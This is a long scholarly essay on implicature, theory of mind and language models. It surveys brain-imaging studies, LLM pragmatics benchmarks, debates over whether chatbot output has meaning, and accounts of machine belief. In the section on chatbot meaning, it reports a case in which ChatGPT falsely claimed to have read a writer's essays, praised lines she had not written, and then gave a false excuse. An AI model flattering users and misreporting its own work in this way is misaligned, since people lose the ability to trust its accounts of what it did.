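Neuroscientists find the *theory-of-mind network* by comparing brain activity when people read about a false belief with activity when they read about something such as an out-of-date photograph. The photograph also misrepresents the world, but understanding this doesn't require thinking about a mind. The network includes parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and the temporo-parietal junction, above and behind the ear. A separate *language network*, mostly in the left hemisphere, responds more to sentences than to strings of meaningless words.

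Jana Bašnáková and colleagues (2014) scanned people's brains as they listened to the same sentence used directly and indirectly. "It is hard to give a good presentation" directly answers a general question about presentations, but if a man has asked what you thought of *his* presentation, it implies that his was bad. The indirect use produced more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the right temporo-parietal junction, and frontal regions on both sides of the brain that are involved in language. Since the words were the same, the difference must have come from how listeners processed them.

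Miriam Hauptman, Idan Blank and Evelina Fedorenko (2023) combined 74 experiments, with 1,430 participants in all, that each compared non-literal language with a literal control. The experiments covered ten types of non-literal language, including metaphor, irony and indirect speech. Activity peaked mostly within the language network and the theory-of-mind network, and not in a third network that people use for many kinds of demanding tasks. Non-literal language therefore doesn't seem to activate the theory-of-mind network merely because it is difficult.

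Griceans would expect both networks to be involved, since on their view the hearer works out what the speaker meant from what she said. But participants also had to understand sentences in the literal controls, so the language network was doing extra processing when the language was non-literal. That fits better with Lepore and Stone's view that linguistic rules explain much of how we interpret speakers, or with the idea that hearers adjust the meanings of words. Because the analysis pools ten phenomena, it can't show whether irony relies more on one network and scalar implicature more on the other, as Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos would predict.

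Brain scans also leave it unclear whether people use mindreading to interpret a reply or only do it afterwards. Someone who hears that it is hard to give a good presentation may understand at once that the talk was bad, and then wonder whether the speaker was trying to be kind. Wondering about this would activate the theory-of-mind network even if the network had played no part in the interpretation. Functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures blood flow over several seconds, is too slow to separate these possibilities. A better test would be to disrupt the network briefly and see whether people still understand the reply.

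### Language models as interpreters

A language model learns to continue text, and most chatbots then receive further training on examples of helpful answers. If a model that does no mindreading could interpret implicatures as well as people do, mindreading wouldn't be necessary for the task, though people might still use it. The first step is to establish how well models interpret implicatures.

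Early tests of language models gave mixed results. Laura Ruis and colleagues (2023) asked models whether indirect answers meant yes or no, such as "I wore gloves" in reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?" People were right about 86 per cent of the time. Three of the four types of model did little better than guessing, but models trained on individual instructions did much better. Jennifer Hu and colleagues tested a wider range of remarks in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding* (2022). The largest models were highly accurate, and when they chose a wrong interpretation they tended to choose the literal one, as people do. Hu and colleagues rightly concluded that such behaviour can emerge in a model although nobody has built representations of mental states into it. The model might still have learned such representations, however.

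The version of ChatGPT available in February 2023 interpreted many implicatures correctly but didn't seem to ignore them when it should have. In one of three preregistered experiments, an item described Gus eating the entire cake and Sam saying that Gus ate "most of" it. Across a range of such items, ChatGPT labelled the speaker's statement false 81 per cent of the time. When asked whether the statement was *literally* true or false, it still answered "false" 78 per cent of the time, which wasn't a reliable change. In an earlier study, people's rate of "false" answers fell from 50 to 44 per cent, a small but reliable drop.

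Another of these experiments kept a speaker's answer the same and changed the question. If the question was what Julie had found, "Julie had found a crab or a starfish" suggests that she didn't find both. The suggestion is weaker if the question was *who* had found a crab or a starfish, because the speaker then only needs to name the right person. ChatGPT's judgements didn't change with the question, as people's do.

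These models are now obsolete. *Implicature in Interaction* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) compared six models with 54 people on 30 prompts and found that the larger models came closer to human interpretations, though the strongest model tested was GPT-4o. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that size and some kinds of fine-tuning predict pragmatic skill. It adds that models still perform well below humans overall, but it cites a 2024 source for this.

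The best recent evidence comes from Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition*. They collected 271 implicatures and tested whether models could recognise each one and then give it up when the speaker took it back. For example, Bo asks Aya whether there is anything to help with, and Aya says, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks." This suggests that Bo could buy them. Aya then adds that Cai must have got round to it by now. Ninety people rated how likely each implied claim was, and the models judged it true or false. The newest model was GPT-5.4. These are the results for recognising an implicature:

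| Where the implicatures came from | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| "Some" in recorded telephone calls | 100% | 100% |
| *Wall Street Journal* articles | 90% | 94% |
| Short exchanges from earlier test sets | 91% | 81% |
| Other remarks in recorded telephone calls | 78% | 60% |

Every model shown except one did worse than chance on the remarks in the last row. Models were also worse than people at the combined task of recognising an implicature and then giving it up. The best model managed this for 76 per cent of the short exchanges, compared with 90 per cent for people, and for 40 per cent of the telephone remarks, compared with 72 per cent.

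The gap may be smaller than it appears from these figures. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues counted people as recognising an implicature if their average rating was higher than usual for them, but counted a model only if it judged the implied claim more likely true than false. A model that raised its estimate from 10 to 45 per cent would therefore fail, while a person who did the same might pass. The right answer was also always "true", so scores below chance suggest that models tended to answer "false" when in doubt, which is different from misunderstanding the remark.

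The results for taking an implicature back have a similar problem. For models whose internal probabilities were available, any drop counted as success. For GPT-5.4, the researchers had to estimate the probability from ten answers. If it answered "false" all ten times before the speaker took the implicature back, the estimate couldn't go any lower. The estimate moved in the right direction for only 32 per cent of the telephone remarks, and this limit may explain some of the other cases.

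The perfect scores on "some" are also suspicious, because two of the models got every one of these items right without seeing what the speaker had said. In one item the speaker says that some places "nail them for tax", implying that not all places do. Very few things are true of all places, so a model can get this item right from general knowledge, without using the speaker's choice of "some". Its score therefore doesn't show whether it can interpret a speaker.

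### False-belief tests for models

Michal Kosinski (2024) gave 11 language models 40 false-belief tasks. To pass a task, a model had to answer correctly in eight versions of the story, including several in which the character's belief was true. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

Tomer Ullman (2023) showed that small changes could easily upset such results. In one familiar story, a bag contains popcorn but its label says "chocolate", and a character who reads the label thinks there is chocolate inside. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it was chocolate, which suggests that it was relying on memorised versions of similar stories. But *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes work that traces many such errors to weak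 knowledge of the physical world. A model may correctly infer people's beliefs from what they see but fail to infer that someone can see into a transparent bag, in which case its mistake is about the bag and not about beliefs.

Models are also worse at using a belief than at reporting it. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026) tested models that answer without first writing out any reasoning. They had to choose moves in a game based on what they and a teammate knew. When asked directly what a teammate falsely believed, these models were right 99.7 per cent of the time, but they scored only 64.3 per cent on the part of the game that required them to treat true and false beliefs differently. This score rose to 97.4 per cent when a list of what each player knew replaced the story, so the models had understood the rules but hadn't worked out who knew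 what and applied it without a prompt.

*Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026) makes the same contrast between asking directly what Sally knows and asking what she will do if she wants some milk. Models do worse on the second kind of question. Understanding an implicature is more like answering that kind, because nobody asks Alan what Barb believes about her shift before he interprets her answer. He has to realise for himself that her belief matters.

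### The same words from speakers who know different things

The strongest test of whether a hearer considers the speaker's mind is to keep the words fixed and change what the speaker knows or wants. In an example from Sean Trott and Benjamin Bergen (2018), "It's cold in here" may be a request to turn on the heater, but probably isn't if the speaker knows that the heater is broken. Trott and Bergen found that people who are better at mindreading make more use of such information. In 2024, Cameron Jones, Trott and Bergen gave language models six tests of mindreading, including one based on these requests and one based on Goodman and Stuhlmüller's experiment. The models did as well as people on several tests but made systematic errors on others, especially when they had to interpret a remark in light of what somebody knew.

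Lombardi and Lenci (2025) used a similar design in *Doing Things with Words*. A character asks, "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken.

- If only the listener knows about the handle, he should take the question as a request and explain that the window won't open.
- If only the speaker knows, the listener should take it as a request and try to open the window.
- If both know, and each knows that the other does, the question is probably meant literally. The speaker wants to know whether the window can be opened in spite of the handle.

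In 200 simulations, Lombardi and Lenci asked GPT-4o-mini to choose which of four things the listener would do. Besides the three cases above, they included versions in which the listener was explicitly told what the speaker believed and versions in which the listener wasn't. They report that accuracy was consistently low and that telling the model about the speaker's beliefs did not clearly improve it.

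Their conclusion from this, that language models don't really reason about beliefs, is too strong. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even when they tested it in November 2024. When only the listener knows that the handle is broken, he doesn't need to think about the speaker's mind to realise that he should mention it, so a model that gets this case wrong too may be having trouble with the simulation as a whole. The design is good, but somebody needs to repeat the test with current models.

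*Can Vision-Language Models Infer Speaker's Ignorance?* (2025) tested the opposite inference, from a speaker's words to her ignorance, in two models that accept pictures as well as text. "At least three" suggests more readily than "more than two" that the speaker doesn't know the exact number. The researchers also expected her to seem more ignorant when a rough figure would do than when a precise one was needed. In both models, the phrase had more influence than the context, and GPT-4o didn't use the context as people do. It may have learned only that "at least" tends to go with uncertainty.

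### What a high score would show

A model can get an implicature right without inferring anything about the speaker's mind. The implied claim may be likely anyway, as with the tax example. The wording may be of a kind that usually carries that suggestion, as "can you" usually introduces a request. The test, or one very like it, may have been in the model's training data. Or the model may combine what the speaker said with the facts of the situation, as Gauker thinks people do.

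The teacher's exam results would make a better test. Researchers could tell the model either that she has marked every exam or that she has marked half. In each version, she would say either "Some of the students passed" or "Only some of the students passed", and the model would estimate the probability that not all of them did. If the model takes her knowledge into account, its estimate after "some" should be lower when she has marked only half. After "only some", its estimate should be about the same in both versions, provided it treats her as reliable, because she has explicitly said that not all of them passed. A model that simply lowers its estimate whenever the prompt mentions unmarked exams would do so after both sentences.

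Testers could then change what she wants, for example by adding that she is trying to keep the full results secret until Friday. They should also use unfamiliar stories, without telling the model that her knowledge and aims are relevant. A model that still gave the right pattern of answers would have to track what she knows and wants in some form. That would be good evidence that it attributes beliefs to her, though a critic could still ask whether it uses a general understanding of belief or a collection of narrower rules. The same question arises about people who pass such tests, and it is separate from whether the model has beliefs of its own.

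## Whether a chatbot's words mean anything without intentions behind them

Those tests treat a language model as a hearer, but a chatbot also does half the talking. If a user asks for the capital of Spain, it may answer, "Madrid is the capital of Spain." Most people would call that sentence true. Yet Grice hoped to explain what words mean by what speakers intend, and many philosophers doubt that chatbots intend anything. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, set out the problem as three claims that can't all be true:

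- What chatbots output is meaningful.
- An utterance is meaningful only if whatever produces it has communicative intentions.
- Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

These claims concern the sentence about Madrid. Stone and Stojnić leave aside whether the chatbot itself means that Madrid is the capital. The usual argument that it doesn't is that developers train chatbots to produce text that people rate highly, which a chatbot can do without wanting anyone to believe anything.

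Older machines don't raise this problem. The designers of a station's departure board decided what its messages would tell passengers, so the messages can get their meaning from the designers' intentions. But nobody at OpenAI decides what a phrase like "those pieces" will refer to in one of ChatGPT's replies.

Even people who dislike chatbots have a reason to accept that the output is meaningful, since they can call it false only if it means something. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It falsely replied that it was reading "every word" of them, and it praised lines she hadn't written.

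### Denying that the output is meaningful

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, begin with words that have more than one meaning. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false, even though her hearers would naturally take her to be talking about the cricket bat. If so, what "bat" meant depended on her intention rather than on the most sensible interpretation.

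Pronouns raise the same issue. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and the glasses could belong to either. If a chatbot outputs these sentences and intends nothing by them, Hattiangadi and Schoubye think there is no fact about which of these the sentences mean.

Even words that seem unambiguous have to be connected with a particular language, because any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English, and the speaker's intention determines which of the two she is speaking.

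A speaker's intentions needn't be conscious. Sita associates two concepts with the word "bat", and if her thought about the animal leads her to speak, she implicitly intends to talk about the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has nothing comparable. It breaks text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called a *vector*. They say that "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. Developers can also train the same type of network on protein structures or brain scans, so nothing in the network marks its tokens as language, and if it intends anything, it intends to predict tokens.

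The claim about vectors is true only of the model's first step. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that each token starts with a generic vector, which the network then adjusts to the context, layer by layer. Stone and Stojnić describe how training pushes the vectors for "racket" near "tennis" away from those for "racket" near "din". Millière and Buckner also warn against concluding that a model only predicts tokens just because developers trained it to do so. They call this inference the *redescription fallacy*.

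Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that two different vectors are still just numbers, which can be interpreted in many ways. But this reply leaves less of a contrast between Sita and the model, because on their account her implicit intention is little more than an internal state that represents the animal and leads her to say "bat". The dispute is then about whether a model's internal states represent bats or only the contexts in which people write "bat".

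They also have to explain why chatbots are so useful if their output is meaningless. They answer that readers supply the meaning. If an ant happened to leave a trail in the sand in the shape of Sita's sentence, a passer-by would read it as English by pretending that a competent speaker had produced it, while accepting that the ant hadn't said anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result *ersatz* meaning, and they think it often helps us learn things. If a chatbot, asked whether any mammals can fly, says that a bat can, it makes sense to take "bat" to mean the animal, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and false. But it is hard to believe their claim that, strictly speaking, somebody who took it to mean sports equipment wouldn't have misunderstood the answer.

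Fintan Mallory defended a related view, *fictionalism*, in 2023. In *Conversations with Chatbots*, Connolly describes it as the idea that users play a game of make-believe in which they treat a chatbot's output *as if* it meant something. They aren't deluded, because they know they are pretending. People can learn from make-believe, as when someone says that a town is in the heel of Italy without thinking that the country is a boot.

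Connolly imagines a novelist, Autora, who writes some chapters of a book herself and has a language model trained on her earlier novels write the others. If the model's text is meaningless, a reader who doesn't know about the model moves between meaningful and meaningless chapters without noticing. Connolly uses this example against people who dismiss conversation with chatbots as an illusion, but it is also a difficulty for Mallory, since the reader isn't knowingly pretending. Mallory could reply that Autora chose to publish those chapters, so her intentions are behind them. This reply doesn't help when someone mistakes a website's chatbot for a member of staff, because nobody has approved its answers.

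### Denying that meaning requires intentions

Stone and Stojnić think the sentence about Madrid is true regardless of anybody's intentions. They argue that people's words don't depend on intentions in this way either. A quiz contestant who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may accidentally say, "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She has still said something false, and she loses the point.

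In their view, which word a speaker utters depends on which entry her brain selected from her mental vocabulary. The entry is for a particular word because a chain of use links it to whoever coined that word, and linguistic convention gives the word its meaning. Language models also acquire words from people's use of them and select among them to produce text, so the words they produce have their ordinary meanings too. Word-shaped marks that a wave happens to leave in the sand don't have those meanings, because nothing selected them as words.

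In another of Stone and Stojnić's examples, a doctor gives an instruction he didn't intend. It is five o'clock, and Dr X wants the nurse to give Mary her medication at six. But his watch stopped at four, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, who is now in Room 9, where he thinks Mary is. He looks at his watch, points at Room 9, and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." The nurse gives the medication to Jane at seven, and can fairly claim to have followed the instruction. If words meant something only when they matched the speaker's intention, Dr X wouldn't have given any instruction.

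This approach also handles Sita's remark about the bat. She selected the entry for the animal, so what she said was false, and we can explain why without mentioning her intention. Her case therefore doesn't favour Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, and the contestant's slip counts against it.

However, Dr X did intend to speak English and to give the nurse an instruction. His case shows that words can mean something other than what the speaker intended, but not that they can mean something when the speaker intends nothing. To argue that they can, Stone and Stojnić compare chatbots to a chess program. The program's output counts as chess moves because its designers made it conform to the rules, though it doesn't intend to follow them. The comparison is convincing for words like "Madrid", whose meaning is already settled.

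Pronouns are harder. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling, and to Stanley if the sentence compares what Phil and Liz did to him. Stone and Stojnić hold that these two readings have different structures, and that in each structure a rule of English determines who "him" refers to. Their evidence is that people hear a mistake in "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her", as if the speaker had called Reagan "her". If people were only working out whom the speaker had in mind, they would choose Thatcher.

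This is good evidence that rules restrict what pronouns can refer to. But when a sentence allows several structures, as the one about the red glasses does, something must still determine which one the speaker produced. Stone and Stojnić can appeal to the process in a person's brain that produced the sentence, but for a chatbot they need evidence that it selects one structure over another. The evidence they cite is mainly about the senses of single words.

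Mitchell Green and Jan Michel (2022) also do without communicative intentions, but they more ambitiously try to show how a machine could perform speech acts. Connolly explains that they rely on Armstrong's proposal that a speaker needs only an objective. They think some intentions, such as one that a person has formed but isn't yet acting on, are closely connected to consciousness, whereas something could have an objective without being conscious. This removes one obstacle, but a machine would still need the right objective to assert something, and producing text that people rate highly isn't the same objective as informing them.

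### New names for new things

The remaining option is that chatbots do have communicative intentions. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold the strongest version of this view, regarding ChatGPT as a full linguistic and cognitive agent with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what a communicative intention would be if ChatGPT had one.

Lederman and Mahowald argue more cautiously in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first asking how much of a model's output could be meaningful if the model had no intentions. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if the page blew into the copier by accident, because its words come from words a person wrote. A program that picks words at random from its training data copies each of them in a similar way. But if it happens to produce "Shakespeare was born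 in 1564", they judge that the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the program put those words together by chance.

A program that replaces the names in existing sentences with other names might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the sentence's structure. Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models preserve something more general, which they call *intelligibility*. A model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text, while one trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. So even a completely new sentence can inherit its meaning from what people wrote.

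Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to the statistics of text. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings, and whose writings have the same statistics as ours. A model trained on those writings would be identical to one trained on ours. But a photocopier would also make the same copies whichever language the page was in, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful. So their thought experiment doesn't rule out that a model's output can inherit meaning.

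Lederman and Mahowald think that inheritance can't explain names that a model makes up. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person, and give some facts. It described a "Marion Starlight" who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and died by execution in the Thermidorian Reaction. They also suggest a task in which a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it, and then describes it using those names. The parts didn't exist until the model drew them. The argument goes like this:

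1. "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre.
2. Nobody whose writing is in the training data used the name for him, so it can't have inherited this reference.
3. On the standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to something with it.
4. So either some person's intention did this, or the model had one.

They consider four groups of people whose intentions might explain the reference, starting with those who rated the model's answers during training. But they suspect that a model without this training could do the task as well. Another group is the designers, whose intentions might work like those of a thermometer's makers. A thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has thought about, because its makers intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. But one team might build a model as a chatbot while another builds the same model only to measure how probable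 sentences are, and it would be odd if the name referred to Robespierre only in the first team's version.

The person who wrote the prompt may have intended the new name to refer to whoever the text describes. But Lederman and Mahowald think the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had produced the same prompt. The last explanation is that readers give the name its reference by interpreting it. If a reader's interpretation were enough, a frog that croaked something like "rain" before wet days would be speaking English. Lederman and Mahowald find this explanation the most promising of the four, but think it needs more work.

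They conclude only that made-up names are *some* evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, on the view that a system has these states if attributing them explains its behaviour well. They also have some sympathy for the reply that the names don't refer to anything.

Stone and Stojnić reject step 3. Suppose a friend playing the same game tries to describe another revolutionary, Paul Barras, but misremembers the history and produces the text about Marion Starlight. Stone and Stojnić say that the text is about Robespierre, whatever the friend intended, but this isn't obvious. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it. Gödel proved it, but Lucy has said something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. The friend might likewise have said false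 things about Barras.

The picture task supports Stone and Stojnić better. If the friend draws a rooster and a frog and says "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker", then Ted is the rooster, even if she meant to name them the other way round. Her sentence determines which animal has which name, and a model's sentence could do the same. A model's use of names it has made up is therefore rather weak evidence that it has intentions.

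### Implicating something to a chatbot

Even if Stone and Stojnić are right about what a chatbot's sentences mean, that doesn't settle whether a chatbot can implicate anything, because conventional meaning doesn't supply conversational implicatures. Connolly describes leaving a long, boring film. A friend asks what he thought of it, and he replies that he was delighted when the credits started rolling, implicating that he didn't enjoy it. In June 2023 he made the same remark to a version of the chatbot Claude that he had set up to ask about the film *The Tree of Life*. It responded appropriately, as if he had expressed a negative opinion.

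Connolly argues that, on Grice's definition, he didn't implicate anything to the chatbot:

1. For a speaker to implicate q, the hearer must presume that the speaker is cooperating and suppose that he believes q.
2. The speaker must also believe that the hearer can work this out.
3. Presuming and supposing are kinds of belief.
4. Chatbots have no beliefs.
5. So chatbots can't implicate anything, and people can't implicate anything to them.

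If chatbots have no beliefs, Grice's definition does imply that they can't implicate anything, because the speaker has to think that the hearer can grasp the implicature. But it doesn't rule out people implicating things *to* chatbots. Grice requires that the hearer *is to* presume cooperation and that supposing the speaker thinks q is *necessary* to make sense of the remark. He doesn't require the hearer to actually presume or suppose anything. If Connolly's friend had been daydreaming, Connolly would still have implicated that he disliked the film.

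On Grice's definition, a speaker implicates something to a chatbot only if she thinks it can work out or grasp the implicature. Many users probably do think this. Someone whom Connolly has convinced may not, and then she implicates nothing by typing a remark, even if her neighbour would implicate something by typing the same one. This result is strange, but Grice's definition has the same consequence for people. If Barb thinks Alan has never heard of the rota, she can't use it to implicate that she isn't coming.

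Connolly considers three possible solutions without choosing between them. One is to say that chatbots do something that works like believing. He cites an experiment by Park and colleagues (2023) in which characters run by language models shared information, arranged to meet and organised events in a simulated town. He accepts that researchers would still have to show how a machine could have such capacities and how they would work.

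Another response is to deny that chatbots really converse. On Mallory's view, the exchange counts as a conversation because the human pretends that it is one. That might describe the chatbot's side reasonably well, but it is less plausible for Connolly's own remark, since a person who hates a film and hints at this to a chatbot isn't pretending to have an opinion.

Connolly also suggests requiring less of the participants, as Green and Michel do when they replace intentions with objectives. But the objectives they describe don't include getting the hearer to recognise those objectives. Their account may therefore explain how a machine could assert something, but it doesn't yet explain how a machine could hint at something.

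### "It has a very good café"

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether a museum suits children, and it answers, "It has a very good café." If a friend said this, it would normally suggest that the museum has little else to offer children. The table shows what each account implies about that suggestion, although the theorists didn't discuss this case.

| Account | If the chatbot has no beliefs or intentions | If it thinks the museum is unsuitable and is hinting at this |
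|---|---|---|
| Grice's definition | Not implicated | Implicated |
| Gauker | The parent can infer it only if such answers usually go with unsuitable museums | The same |
| Sbisà | Implicated, if the answer entitles readers to infer it | The same |
| Bianchi | Not implicated, because nobody means it | Implicated |
| Kasmirli | The answer may implicate it, but the chatbot doesn't | The chatbot implicates it |
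| Geurts | Depends on whether anyone is answerable for it | The chatbot is committed to it, if it can have commitments |
| Lepore and Stone | No rule supplies it | No rule supplies it |
| Relevance theory | Not communicated, though the parent may think it is | Communicated |

The view that the answer implicates something, though the chatbot doesn't, is attractive, but it leaves unclear what the answer implicates. A friend who thinks hungry children are the worst thing about museums might mention the café as a recommendation. Kasmirli holds that the speaker's intentions determine which background assumptions a hearer should use. If the chatbot has no intentions, there are none to settle whether its answer is a recommendation or a warning. The parent could rely on what people usually mean by such answers, but Kasmirli's own example of Senator Bloggs shows that common assumptions don't always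 settle the matter.

For Geurts, the question is who owes the parent an apology if the museum turns out to have a wonderful children's gallery. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton (2026) argues that language models follow the norms of language well but can't take responsibility for what they say. Leighton warns that confusing the two could let companies avoid answering for harm their systems cause. If the chatbot was on the museum's website, the parent could reasonably complain to the museum. If she used a general-purpose chatbot, it is less clear whom she should blame.

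She may be able to learn something from the answer even if nobody has implicated anything. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the museum suits children. Suppose also that the chatbot mentions only the café in 10 per cent of its answers about museums that suit children and in 30 per cent of its answers about museums that don't. After reading its answer, the probability that this museum is unsuitable is

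(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 3/4.

This is the pragmatic listener's calculation from the Rational Speech Acts model, with how the chatbot tends to answer in place of a speaker's goals. The parent treats the answer as a doctor treats spots, as a sign that something is probably the case. She is unlikely to know the percentages, though. She might assume that the chatbot leaves out the same kinds of things people do, since it was trained on their writing, but this would mislead her if the museum had instructed it to promote the café.

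The parent could ask a friend, "Do you mean that it's no good for children?" A chatbot's account of its own answer may be less reliable than a friend's. When Guinzburg challenged ChatGPT, it replied that it could usually read her essays on the website Medium but had been unable to open one on Substack. According to Stone and Stojnić, it hadn't read the ones on Medium either. The parent would do better to ask the chatbot what a six-year-old can do at the museum, and then check the answer.

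## Whether language models have beliefs

On Grice's account, a chatbot can't hint that a museum is unsuitable for children unless it believes this. Connolly assumes that chatbots don't have beliefs, while Cappelen and Dever hold that ChatGPT does. People who disagree about this may differ over what chatbots can do, what a belief is, or both.

*Representationalism* is the view that beliefs and desires are internal states that represent the world and cause behaviour in the right way. *Interpretationism* is the view that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its behaviour well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them.

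The best-known interpretationist is the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) applies his view to chatbots. Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. We can use the laws of physics, or we can assume that it will work as its designers intended. We can also take the *intentional stance*, which means working out what it ought to believe and want, given what it needs and can perceive, and predicting that it will act rationally. For example, we can predict that a thirsty animal that can see a pond will probably go to it, unless the animal has also seen a predator there.

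According to Dennett (1987), a believer is any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. He adds that we should take this stance only if it lets us predict what we couldn't feasibly predict otherwise, and that we shouldn't make the beliefs more specific than the predictions require. We might treat a thermostat as believing only that something is too something, not that the room is too hot, because it can't tell rooms and temperatures from anything else.

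On this view, nothing inside the system has to correspond to each belief. A representationalist looks for an internal state that corresponds to the belief. Millière and Buckner explain that such a state must carry information about what it represents, and that the system must use this information. The state must also be capable of being wrong. If a state in a frog's brain responds to both flies and bees, we need a reason to say that it represents flies and is mistaken about bees, rather than that it correctly represents "fly or bee". The usual reason is that evolution or learning selected the state for detecting flies.

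Researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found states in it that meet at least the first two conditions. They could read the position on the board from the model's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a board with one square altered, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Later work suggests that the model relies on many separate and sometimes conflicting rules, so it may not have a single consistent picture of the board.

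Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe a case where interpretationists and representationalists would look for different evidence. A user tells a chatbot, for example, that she is a vegetarian, and the chatbot uses this later in the conversation. An interpretationist can explain this by saying that the chatbot believes she is a vegetarian. A representationalist might agree, but would also look for an internal state with that content and check whether it affected the later reply.

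### Where Balzac got married

Frankish tried the intentional stance on a version of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-3.5. He asked where the novelist Honoré de Balzac got married, and it answered that he married Ewelina Hańska in Berdychiv, Ukraine. Frankish then asked some related questions:

- Was Balzac in Rome on the day of his wedding? (No.)
- Where was his bride that day? (Also in Berdychiv.)
- If Balzac is Sally's favourite author and she wants to visit the town where her favourite author got married, where should she go? (Berdychiv.)

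Frankish thinks we could have predicted these answers only by ascribing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac got married in Berdychiv. ChatGPT also had to take into account, for example, that the bride was at her own wedding, so it wasn't just repeating a stored fact.

However, Berdychiv is the right answer, so this isn't a false-belief test. Someone who had looked up Balzac's wedding could have predicted the replies without thinking about ChatGPT's beliefs. In another trial, ChatGPT said that Balzac got married in Paris. That would have been a better conversation in which to ask where Sally should go, since only someone who ascribed a false belief to ChatGPT would expect it to send her to Paris.

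The chat program also fed the whole conversation back to the model with each new question, so the word "Berdychiv" was already in its input when Frankish asked about the bride. Asking each question in a new conversation would have been a stricter test.

One might also say that ChatGPT believes something only about words, for example that "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is an acceptable sentence to use. Frankish suspects that this would lead to the same predictions as saying it believes Balzac was married there. If so, an interpretationist needn't choose between the two beliefs. A representationalist would have to ask whether the model's internal states represent the wedding or only the sentence.

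### Sixteen questions about each case

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) used the same idea in a much larger test. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and had to consider whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to identify hidden enemies, and had to consider whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it had to consider whether the average result of a social science experiment would be higher under condition A than condition B.

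Each case came with 16 questions. Three were about how likely something was, and the model had to answer with a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Of these, one gave no further guidance, four specified how probable the disease had to be for the model to say yes, four specified how bad each kind of mistake would be, and four offered a bet.

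Smolin and Wilder matched these last twelve questions so that anyone who maximises expected value would treat them alike. Suppose a bet gains *r* points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if he doesn't. If *p* is the probability that he has it, the bet is worth

*rp* − (1 − *p*),

which is positive when *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). So if *r* is 2, the model should accept the bet when it thinks the probability is above one third. It should make the same choice if the instruction is to screen anyone whose probability of disease is at least one third, or if missing a case is twice as bad as screening someone unnecessarily. The other values of *r* were 4, 9 and 19. These questions state what is at stake, which helps with the problem of Barb's umbrella.

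For each case, Smolin and Wilder fitted a single number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the language model's degree of belief. Their formula for the yes-or-no decisions can be written as

odds of yes = (odds of *z* ÷ odds of *t*)^β,

where the odds of a probability *x* are *x*/(1 − *x*). Here *t* is the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and β is how sharply its answers change around that point. If *z* is 1/2 and *t* is 1/3, their odds are 1 and 1/2, so the ratio is 2. If β is 1, the model says yes with a probability of 2/3. If β is 4, the odds are 16 to 1, and the probability is 16/17.

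They estimated *t* and β for each question but kept them the same for every case in a domain. They also required β to be positive, so that a higher degree of belief always made "yes" more likely. Without restrictions like these, a single number could encode any pattern of answers, so predicting the answers from that number would show very little.

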